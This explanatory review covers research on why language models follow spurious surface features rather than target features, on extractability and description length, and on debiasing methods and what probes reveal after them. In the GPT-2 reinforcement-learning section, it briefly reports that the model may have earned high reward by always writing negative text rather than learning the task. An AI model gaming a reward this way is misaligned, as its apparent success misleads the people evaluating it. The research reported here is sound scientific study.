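Every model was fine-tuned on the 20 tasks in MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, such as an irregular past-tense verb, with one of five surface features, such as title case. In one task, the training sentences with label 1 have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", and those with label 0 have neither. Either feature therefore predicts the label of every training sentence. The test sentence "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has the "-ing" verb but no "the", so the model's answer shows which feature it relies on. The test sentences also come from new templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a template.

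The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface one. The test set contains sentences with only the linguistic feature and sentences with only the surface feature. A model that requires both features would label every sentence 0 and score 0, so this test detects that rule, which the English test of Lovering and colleagues could not.

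Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature without a competing feature. Most scored near the maximum, even with little pre-training. But models pre-trained on less than 100 million words learned two features poorly: the presence of an adjective, and a construction that separates "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The researchers excluded runs that failed these checks from the comparison.

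When the training data fitted both the linguistic and the surface rule, only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic features with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface feature. The other models mostly followed the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences in which the two features conflict, labelled according to the linguistic feature. The table shows how many of these sentences were needed before the models followed linguistic features more often than surface ones.

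| Words of pre-training | Conflicting sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | change already under way with none |

Models learn to detect linguistic features well before they learn to favour them. A model pre-trained on 10 million words can classify sentences by whether the main verb ends in "-ing" when that is the only cue, yet still rely on the word "the" when both cues fit. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pre-training text a model needs to develop a linguistic preference is used to learn which features matter, since extracting the features takes much less.

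Under Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, the change in preference could instead follow from a change in extractability, if MDL(t) kept falling between 1 million and 30 billion words. The checks could have missed this because they measured only accuracy, and a feature can get easier to extract long after accuracy has reached its maximum. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

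The models also differ in size and type of training text, as well as in the amount. Those trained on 1 million words had 45 million weights, while the rest had 125 million, and RoBERTa-base's training text included news and web pages. None of the models tested was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the amount of text at which the preference appears is known only roughly. BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words, falls within this gap.

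The results depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without conflicting examples, but their reliance on title case was hard to overcome. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflicting sentences to switch to the verb feature, and the models pretrained on 1 billion words needed 100. Only RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature when the surface cue was the word "the".

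A smaller set of these tasks has since become part of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that the winning entries used an encoder design named LTG-BERT and outperformed models trained on trillions of words in the overall evaluation. Yet in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), a small LTG-BERT still leaned towards surface features, scoring below zero on five of six ambiguous tasks, with scores from −0.96 to 0.12. On one task the average was −0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.80, so repeated training runs could end up following opposite features. But this model scored only 0.43 on one of the unambiguous checks, so some of its surface preference may come from not having learned the linguistic feature at all.

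### Availability and predictivity

Without the conflicting sentences, both features in the MSGS training data predict the label equally well. In real datasets, spurious features usually predict the label less well than the target feature, but a model may still follow them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied two properties of a feature separately. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. It is close in meaning to extractability, but Hermann and colleagues set availability when they built the data, while extractability is measured as a description length on a trained or pre-trained model.

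They generated each example from two numbers, one for the target feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity ρ is how often its sign matches the class. They multiplied each number by a scale a, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two vectors to form the input. A larger scale makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label. They could also pass a feature through random nonlinear layers to make it harder to recover.

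Because both features are noisy, even the best possible classifier for the data may use the spurious one. Hermann and colleagues therefore counted only each network's reliance beyond that classifier's. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they favoured a feature that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90%. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and very small in linear ones.

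They also give a theoretical reason. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as regression with a fixed *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. This makes it possible to calculate how sensitive the network's output is to the scale of each feature. In a linear network the sensitivities are equal. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs), the difference between them has the same sign as

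a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where μ is the average distance of a feature from zero in its own class, before scaling. Higher predictivity means a larger μ. The network is thus more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and μ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and 85% to a μ of 1.04, so the less predictive feature gets the upper hand once its scale is more than 1.24 times the other's.

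The theorem predicts the direction of the preference but gives little information about its size. The first eight derivatives that Hermann and colleagues use to measure sensitivity are the same for both features, and the difference appears only in the ninth. The proof also relies on a quadratic approximation of the kernel and on features with little noise. The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect some preference for available features in nonlinear networks, while the evidence that the preference can be large comes from the experiments.

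Hermann and colleagues also ran experiments on photographs. Networks that classified birds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they did better on birds against misleading backgrounds when the researchers removed patches of the background or took out its colour. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, behaved the same way. These experiments changed availability directly, so they are closer to a causal test than any correlation across feature pairs, though they concern images rather than text.

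How available a feature is depends on the model as well as the data. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes handwritten digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner for even numbers and the bottom right corner for odd ones. A network that processes pieces of the image separately and ignores where they came from can't use the patch. An ordinary fully connected network learns to associate the patch's location with the label and does badly on the test data. The paper explains such differences in terms of usable information. It argues that a model will tend to rely on a spurious feature when its family of networks can extract more information from that feature than from the target.

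Evidence from text classifiers suggests that predictivity alone is a poor guide to reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa classifiers did not use a pattern with an odds ratio of 10. The largest effect they found came from a pattern with an odds ratio of only 3.5, an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on average. This overlap occurs in 88.5% of training pairs, so frequency may explain the effect just as well as availability. Ravuru and Srivastava did not measure how easily the models could extract either pattern.

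Marty and colleagues point out that more training data moves a model towards the target feature only if the target is the better predictor in that data. When the watermark predicted the label better than the digit's shape, networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to the watermark once they had enough data to learn it.

### GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a GPT-2 model already adapted to IMDb film reviews. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-reward outputs more likely. Each prompt was a short prefix followed by the beginning of a review. GPT-2 got a high reward for continuing in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature,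 and in a negative tone otherwise. A separate classifier judged the tone.

They measured description lengths as Lovering and colleagues did. The table gives the average description lengths in bits and the share of s-only prompts that GPT-2 needed in training to earn a high reward on s-only prompts in the test.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | S-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
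| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating above 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dollar sign, after the hash sign | A hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
| A dollar sign, before the hash sign | A hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

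The order is what the hypothesis predicts. The top and bottom rows are a useful comparison because they use the same two features with the roles reversed. When the training data contained no s-only prompts, the reward on both s-only and t-only test prompts also rose with the ratio. The second and third rows are weaker evidence because their ratios have standard deviations of 0.05 and the measurements barely separate them, although the s-only share needed differs by a factor of five.

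MDL(t) alone puts the tasks that needed s-only prompts in the same order and separates them from the three that needed none. MDL(s) alone does not, since the task with the highest requirement has a spurious feature of 171 bits and a task with no requirement has one of 169 bits. For BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, MDL(s) was the better predictor. The two sets of experiments together are stronger evidence that both description lengths matter than either set is alone. MDL(t) and the outcome also overlap less in the GPT-2 experiment than in the original design, because the classifier for MDL(t) learns to detect a feature, whereas the outcome is the tone of generated text.

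Results on t-only prompts were mixed. Adding s-only prompts also raised the reward on t-only prompts when the target was the film rating. When the target was the opening dash, that reward was high from the start. In most of the other tasks, GPT-2 did not learn from s-only prompts to respond to the target feature when the spurious one was absent. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt separately, which would leave it with no rule for a fourth.

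In the task with the even number of spaces, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply as the share of s-only prompts rose. At a share of 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts have the target feature, so a model that always writes negative text is right three times out of four. Cruz and colleagues think GPT-2 may have learned to do this. If so, its high reward on s-only prompts is not evidence that it relies on the target feature, and the 50% in the table is better read as a failure to learn the task.

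The researchers also excluded runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had not converged. This is reasonable in practice, but it excludes a model that fails by always writing positive text and keeps one that fails by always writing negative text. The results describe only the runs that met this condition, and reinforcement learning in general may be less orderly.

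Similar experiments with a larger GPT-2 and with toxic text gave the same positive correlation. Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to measure description lengths for the larger model, so they used the smaller model's. This weakens the evidence from the larger model, because the ratio for the same pair of features can differ a good deal between models.

### A single strength for each feature

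Six pairs, or even Lovering and colleagues' 20, are too few to map how features compete. An informal study from August 2026 tested far more in Qwen3-1.7B, a small generative language model. The researchers defined 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, emotional or neutral, and truthful or false. They could combine these into 663 pairs, and they trained a classifier on each pair twice, once for each direction of the correlation, for a total of 1,326 contests. In one contest, the classifier learns to separate Spanish code from English prose. The researchers then test it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it classifies by language or by type of text.

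They ran each contest with a fully fine-tuned model and with a linear probe on the frozen model's vectors, averaged over the passage. They measured the margin of victory in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the classifier thinks one label is than the other. They then looked for a strength S for each feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ S(A) − S(B)

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths is used to predict which one wins. When the researchers left out one pair, estimated the strengths from all the others and predicted its result, they picked the right winner for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% in probing. Whole-passage features such as language and leetspeak (spelling with digits for letters) were among the strongest, and lying and flattery were among the weakest.

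The high accuracy means that competition between features is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A nearly always beats C. The strengths come from the results of other contests, so the accuracy does not mean that a measurement of extractability predicted the winners. The probes in this study learn from data in which two features always occur together, and the researcher measures preference directly by checking which one they learned. A description-length probe learns one feature at a time, with the other held fixed, and the resulting description length is supposed to predict that preference.

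For the probe, some algebra shows why one number per feature is nearly enough. Let d_A be the change in the average vector when feature A switches from one value to the other, and d_B the same for feature B. Suppose the changes simply add up. The two training classes then differ by d_A + d_B, and a strongly regularised linear probe scores inputs along roughly that direction. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, a test passage in which the features conflict lies at ½(d_A − d_B), so its score is

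½(d_A − d_B) · (d_A + d_B) = ½(|d_A|² − |d_B|²)

The feature that moves the vectors more dominates, and its strength is half the squared size of that movement. This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that scale hardly matters in linear networks. Regularisation is a likely reason, since it discourages the large weights a probe would need to make full use of a feature that moves the vectors only slightly.

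Fine-tuning followed this rule much less closely. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between probe strength and fine-tuning strength was 0.63, a relation the researchers call weak. The correlation had been 0.87 for the first 21 features they tried, before they added planted words, fixed phrases and several kinds of behaviour. The size of a feature's effect on the vectors had a correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuning strength when averaged over the passage, but 0.85 when measured at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

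These results bear on a question the original experiments left open, which is whether probes on frozen vectors can predict what fine-tuning will do. In Qwen, probes on the vector that feeds the answer predict this well, while probes on an average over the passage are mediocre predictors. That would favour probing the CLS vector in BERT, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods in that model.

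Counterexamples helped in this study too, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues could not have noticed this, because their English training sets all started from the same size. The result fits the formula of Marty and colleagues. If following the spurious feature adds c bits for each counterexample and none elsewhere, then k counterexamples add kc bits, and the learner should switch to the target feature when kc exceeds the extra bits needed to learn it. Dataset size affects this threshold only slightly, through c. By this reasoning, the 261 counterexamples in MNLI matter more than their 0.07% share suggests. BERT's failure on HANS would then have to come mainly from how much harder entailment is to learn than overlap, and from the negation rule that covers about half of the counterexamples.

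The researchers also added all the examples of one conflicting kind to the training data and tested on the other kind. In the earlier experiments' terms, this is like training on "both", "neither" and s-only examples and testing on t-only ones. The classifier got the kind left out of training right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the spurious feature was much stronger than the target. This is consistent with the trouble GPT-2 and the LSTMs had with t-only examples.

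A single number per feature does not fully predict what a model learns in fine-tuning. When happy passages were confident and sad ones hesitant, the model learned mood, but when happy passages were hesitant and sad ones confident, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, some 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. With six features instead of two, the probe results only partly agreed with the fine-tuning results.

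The ranking carried over to other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the fine-tuning ranks in four larger models from three families correlated with those in Qwen3-1.7B at 0.82 to 0.92. Training on preferences between two answers also produced the same winners as ordinary fine-tuning, at least for pairs with a clear difference in strength.

An AI system ran most of the experiments from the researchers' designs, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. Their main worry is the passages, which language models wrote and labelled and the researchers only spot-checked. The other experiments support the broad pattern, but the exact percentages need independent replication.

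### What others have repeated

When two features fit the training data equally well, networks tend to follow the one that is easier to extract. This most general part of the prediction has held up well in GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning and in image networks, and the Qwen experiments with competing features are at least consistent with it. It also seems safe to say that counterexamples reduce reliance on a spurious feature, and that models need more of them when the target feature is relatively hard to extract. RoBERTa needed fewer counterexamples with more pre-training, which fits the prediction if pre-training made the linguistic features easier to extract.

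The specific formula, MDL(s)/MDL(t), has been tested much less. Of the later studies of pre-trained language models described here, only the one on GPT-2 calculated it, for a handful of artificial prefixes. There is no comparable test on a dataset such as MNLI, where many cues overlap. No one appears to have carried out the intermediate training that Lovering and colleagues proposed.

The prediction also remains untested on newer BERT-style encoders. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure both extractability and reliance in DeBERTa or ModernBERT. The closest recent work on encoders is by Ravuru and Srivastava, who tested reliance causally in BERT and RoBERTa.

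## Debiased models from which the bias is easier to extract

Researchers also probe models after fine-tuning to check whether they still depend on a spurious feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) compares ordinary fine-tuned BERT models with *debiased* ones, which were fine-tuned using methods meant to reduce reliance on a spurious feature. The debiased models did better on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, but a probe could usually extract overlap from their vectors more easily than from those of the ordinary models. One might expect the reverse if a training method stops BERT from answering by overlap.

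### Three ways to train against a cue

All the debiasing methods in the study use a second, weaker network called the *bias model*, which learns to predict the label from the spurious feature. One kind receives only hand-picked cues, such as full word overlap. Another is TinyBERT, whose 4.4 million weights are supposed to be too few to learn anything but simple patterns. A third is a full-sized BERT trained on only about 2,000 examples. The bias model's predictions change the main model's loss, and researchers discard the bias model after training.

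Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, introduced *debiased focal loss* (DFL). Let p_b be the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label, and p_m the probability that the main model gives to it. Then

loss = −(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where γ sets the strength of the debiasing and is usually 2. An example that the bias model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives only 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the cue misleads.

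In a *product of experts* (PoE), the two models answer together during training. Their lists of label probabilities, b and m, combine as

c = softmax(log b + log m)

and the loss depends on c. Suppose there are two labels and the main model is undecided. If the bias model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability is 0.9, and little error remains for the main model to correct. If the bias model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1 and the training signal is nine times as large. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, justify the multiplication by assuming that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the input. The main model then only has to learn what the rest of the input indicates.

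*Confidence regularisation*, from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every example but makes the main model less certain about the easy ones. An ordinary fine-tuned "teacher" first produces probabilities q for each label. The method then flattens them according to p_b:

S_j = q_j^(1 − p_b) / Σ_k q_k^(1 − p_b)

The main model learns to reproduce S instead of the original labels. If the teacher assigns three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and p_b is 0.9, the new targets are about 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. If p_b is 0.1, the first target is about 0.97.

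These losses depend only on the main model's predictions and do not penalise it for encoding the spurious feature, so there was little reason to expect the feature to disappear from the vectors. It is more surprising that the feature becomes easier to extract.

### The probing datasets

Mendelson and Belinkov probed for three features. *Overlap* and *subsequence* correspond to the first two HANS heuristics. *Negation* is present when the hypothesis contains one of 27 words such as "no", "never" and "didn't". For each feature, they took every example with it from the original dataset and added an equal number without it, so that the feature's frequency could not affect the code length. For overlap in MNLI, this gave 18,542 training examples, half of them with the feature. That half contains nearly four times as many fully overlapping pairs as McCoy and colleagues counted, so the two teams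 must have matched words differently.

The linear probe received the frozen model's CLS representation. Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability as compression, using the online code with a first block of 2% of the labels. They trained every model with five random seeds and reported the averages.

The probe for overlap could partly be detecting entailment, because 89% of overlapping pairs in MNLI are entailments by McCoy and colleagues' count, against about a third of other pairs. A probe that detected only entailment would be right about 78% of the time, but the probe on ordinary fine-tuned BERT was right 88.8% of the time. Mendelson and Belinkov also found the same trends when they probed each label separately.

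### Compression and accuracy after debiasing

The table gives their MNLI results. "Joint" means the bias model and the main model were trained at the same time. The accuracies are for the non-entailed HANS pairs of the matching type.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
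| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| DFL, hand-picked cues, joint | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| PoE, hand-picked cues, joint | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| DFL, small sample | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| DFL, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| DFL, TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
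| PoE, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| PoE, TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

All eight debiased models have higher compression than ordinary fine-tuned BERT and do better on HANS. In the largest change, the compression of overlap rises from 3.2 to 4.9, which reduces its description length by about a third. HANS accuracy varies a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points for ordinary fine-tuning on overlap, but compression is much more stable.

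The absolute compressions are probably too high by a constant factor. Random guessing on balanced data takes 1 bit per label, a compression of 1. Yet the random model gets 1.4 for overlap with only 60% accuracy, and the pre-trained model gets 1.57 for negation in MNLI with 53% accuracy. This would happen if the no-learning code were in bits and the probe's loss in nats, because guessing would then give a compression of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. If so, the true compressions are about 0.69 times the reported ones, and the comparisons between models are unaffected.

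The results for negation change in the same direction, though by less on two of the three datasets. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim. In its challenge set, the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. The "hard" sets for SNLI and MNLI contain examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Dataset | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Challenge accuracy, ordinary (%) | Challenge accuracy, debiased (%) |
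|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 | 56.0 | 56.2–62.2 |
| SNLI | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 | 80.5 | 80.1–82.9 |
| MNLI | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 | 76.7 | 75.6–77.8 |

Compression rose even for some models in the last two rows that gained nothing on the challenge set. But it did not always rise. On SNLI, the compression for overlap fell from 4.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.2 with confidence regularisation and 4.1 with one version of DFL, and both methods improved accuracy on HANS.

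Mendelson and Belinkov go further and claim that the more a method debiases a model's predictions, the more bias its representations encode. For each feature and dataset, they correlated the gain in challenge accuracy with compression across the debiased models. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the seventh, for negation in MNLI, was −0.26. Each correlation uses only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level by itself. An experiment with one method, DFL, provides better evidence for the claim. When they raised γ from 1 to 4 in a DFL model, the compression of overlap and subsequence increased.

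Nine standard probing tasks, including verb tense and the number of the subject, were also used to check whether debiasing makes everything easier to extract. On these tasks, debiased models had slightly higher compression than ordinary fine-tuned BERT, but the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. For example, the compression of subject number rose from 1.83 to 1.96. Debiasing therefore increases compression much more for the spurious features than for grammar in general.

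### Why the cue might stay

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that debiasing improves predictions without producing unbiased representations, and they call for methods that do both. They add that extractable bias is not necessarily bad. A model must represent negation to handle it well, and their probe only tests whether a negation word is present.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) develops this into a fuller explanation by distinguishing cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are necessary but not sufficient. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it can change the correct label, but it doesn't determine the label without the words around it. If a model learns the combination "not good", a probe can still extract "not" from its vectors. On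 this account, negation should remain easy to extract when a model learns to use it better, whereas an irrelevant cue should become harder to extract once it stops predicting the label.

One test of the idea used short sequences of numbers, where the cue was the symbol 2. In one task the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, and in the other a 2 reversed the label. As the correlation between the cue and the label weakened, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second.

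On MNLI, they compared overlap with an irrelevant cue they had introduced, two exclamation marks that usually accompanied the "neutral" label. The table gives the compression of each cue in RoBERTa-large.

| Training | Overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

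Overlap became slightly easier to extract under every method, which repeats the original finding in another model. Exclamation marks became harder to extract, as predicted, when Joshi and colleagues balanced the data, but barely harder with PoE and no harder with DFL. The explanation therefore works for balanced data but only partly for the methods that Mendelson and Belinkov used.

Whether overlap is a necessary cue is also debatable. Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing a shared word usually changes the label, as when "the actor paid the doctor" becomes "the teacher paid the doctor". But replacing it with a synonym would remove the overlap without changing the label. Even so, a model has to match the words of the two sentences to tell who paid whom, and full overlap should then be easy to detect.

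A second possibility is that the model detects a cue in order to discount it. Clark and colleagues had already observed this in an experiment with an older, recurrent network. They began MNLI hypotheses with a token that usually indicated the label and ended them with another that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, a network trained with PoE gave the label it suggested an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased network would give it 33%. The network had learned to subtract the bias model's expected answer from its own, which required encoding the cue. It also still relied on the cue, since changing the first token would change the output, but the token now pushed the network away from the label it suggested.

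No one has shown that debiased BERT treats word overlap as evidence against entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov report HANS accuracy only for non-entailed pairs, on which a model that did this would score well. Utama and colleagues tested both entailed and non-entailed pairs, and BERT's overall accuracy rose from 61% to 69% with either PoE or confidence regularisation. Any losses on entailed pairs were therefore smaller than the gains on non-entailed pairs, though some over-correction is still possible.

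Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, replicated the original result for MNLI but also found a debiasing method, DCT, that does not make the cue easier to extract. DCT works directly on the representation. It pulls together the vectors of examples that have the same label but dissimilar cues, and pushes apart the vectors of examples that have similar cues but different labels.

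| Method | Compression of overlap | HANS, both labels (%) | Ordinary MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.29 | 61.2 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting of examples | 3.68 | 66.2 | 82.6 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 67.3 | 81.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 64.9 | 84.2 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 68.3 | 84.2 |

The model that performs best on HANS has the lowest compression, and the debiased model with the highest compression improved least. Lyu and colleagues argue that the older methods change only how the model maps a cue to a label, while DCT removes some of the cue itself. The amount removed is small, since a probe could still detect overlap in DCT's vectors with 85% accuracy, down from 89%. Still, the result shows that a model's behaviour can improve without the cue becoming easier to extract.

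### Extractability before and after fine-tuning

These findings seem at first to contradict the hypothesis of Lovering and colleagues, who found that models need more counterexamples when the spurious feature is easy to extract. Here, overlap is often easiest to extract from the models that rely on it least.

But the two studies measured different models at different stages. Lovering and colleagues measured pre-trained models to predict what ordinary fine-tuning would do, while Mendelson and Belinkov measured models after fine-tuning. All of Mendelson and Belinkov's models started from the same pre-trained BERT, where overlap had a compression of 1.9. Extractability before fine-tuning was therefore the same for every row of their table, so the differences between rows come from the training.

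Debiasing changes the other quantity in the hypothesis, the evidence against the spurious feature. Suppose that for every fully overlapping pair in MNLI, a bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.89, its actual share of those pairs, and non-entailment 0.11. DFL with a γ of 2 then gives each entailed pair a weight of about 0.012 and each counterexample 0.79. This raises the counterexamples' share of the total weight on overlapping pairs from 11% to 89%. The hypothesis predicts that a model trained with this much more evidence against overlap will rely on it less, as happened on HANS.

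The measurements also differ in that only Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network during probing, and only they measured the target feature as well as the spurious one. Debiasing may have made the target feature easier to extract by a larger factor than the spurious one, which would have raised the target's relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t).

Compression after fine-tuning is still an ambiguous sign of reliance. It rose from 1.9 to 3.2 during ordinary fine-tuning, when BERT learned to rely on overlap, and rose again during debiasing, when BERT learned to rely on it less. A researcher who saw only a compression of 4.9 could not tell whether BERT had learned to rely on overlap more or less.

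### Gender, where compression sometimes tracks behaviour

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) use the same kind of probe and recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias. They fine-tune RoBERTa on two tasks, with ten seeds for each model. In coreference resolution, the model decides whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy". In occupation prediction, it predicts a person's job from a short biography.

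They debiased the models by changing the training data instead of the loss. For coreference, they removed names, added copies of the examples with male terms swapped for female ones, or did both. For occupation prediction, they deleted gendered words, or balanced men and women within each occupation by repeating or discarding biographies.

For coreference, they measured biased behaviour as the gap in F1 score between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and those that go against them. For occupations, they took the difference between how often the model recognises women and men in each job, and correlated it with the share of women in that job. The last column repeats the measure after they froze the debiased encoder and trained a new output layer on the original, biased data.

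| Task and training data | Compression of gender | Biased behaviour | With new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference, names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Coreference, genders swapped | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Coreference, both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| Occupations, original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, repeated biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
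| Occupations, discarded biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In coreference, compression accounts for 82% of the variation in the score gap across training runs. The models form two clusters, those trained with the swapped examples and those trained without them, so this is closer to a difference between two groups than to a graded relation. In occupation prediction, compression accounts for only 5% of the variation in the measure in the table, and for at most 35% in any of the nine measures tested.

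Experiments that trained only the output layer help explain the weak relation. Discarding biographies cut the behavioural measure from 0.76 to 0.32 but hardly changed compression. When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the output layer on biased data, the measure rose back to 0.70. The encoder had kept the information about gender, but the first output layer had made little use of it. In another test, they trained only an output layer, on balanced data, on top of a RoBERTa that they had not fine-tuned. The measure was 0.15, even though the encoder's vectors had not changed.

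High compression after debiasing may therefore better indicate how easily a model could become biased again than how biased it is now. This matters if someone reuses the encoder for another task. Compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the occupation measure before retraining and 30% after.

Orgad and colleagues note that their results differ from Mendelson and Belinkov's and leave the reason for future work. The results probably differ partly because the probes extract different kinds of information. In the coreference task, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronoun and used the probe to predict the stereotypical gender of the occupation. A model from which this is easy to extract has stored the association that causes the error, which it doesn't need to do the task properly. By contrast, a model that compares two sentences properly will also encode which words they share. In the occupation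 task, the probe predicts the person's actual gender, which pronouns reveal regardless of what the model has learned about jobs.

The effect also depends on the debiasing method. Deleting gendered words removes most of the gender cue from the training text, so preserving it helps little during fine-tuning, and compression fell to 1.70. Repeating biographies leaves the cue in place, and compression doubled, similar to the rise in the overlap experiments.

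### What the challenge sets measure

All these comparisons assume that a better score on a challenge set means less reliance on the cue. This assumption may not fully hold for HANS. Joshi and colleagues report that BERT got only 12.9% of non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 82.5% of non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than four-fifths of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably", so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar, and some of the improvement after debiasing may come from learning to handle it.

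In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) examined the assumption directly for question answering. Their models were trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset, to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They studied seven cues, including the length of the answer and the distance between the answer and words from the question. For each cue, they split the test questions by whether the cue helps and conservatively estimated the gap in accuracy between the two groups. They call this gap *prediction bias*.

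They then debiased BERT against each cue in turn and tested it on three other question-answering datasets. A method from Clark and colleagues, in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias model, reduced prediction bias most on average. But it lowered the score on the other datasets by an average of 5.3 points. Confidence regularisation raised that score by 2.3 points on average but sometimes increased prediction bias. Against the distance cue, for example, it raised the score by 2.8 points and prediction bias by 1.1.

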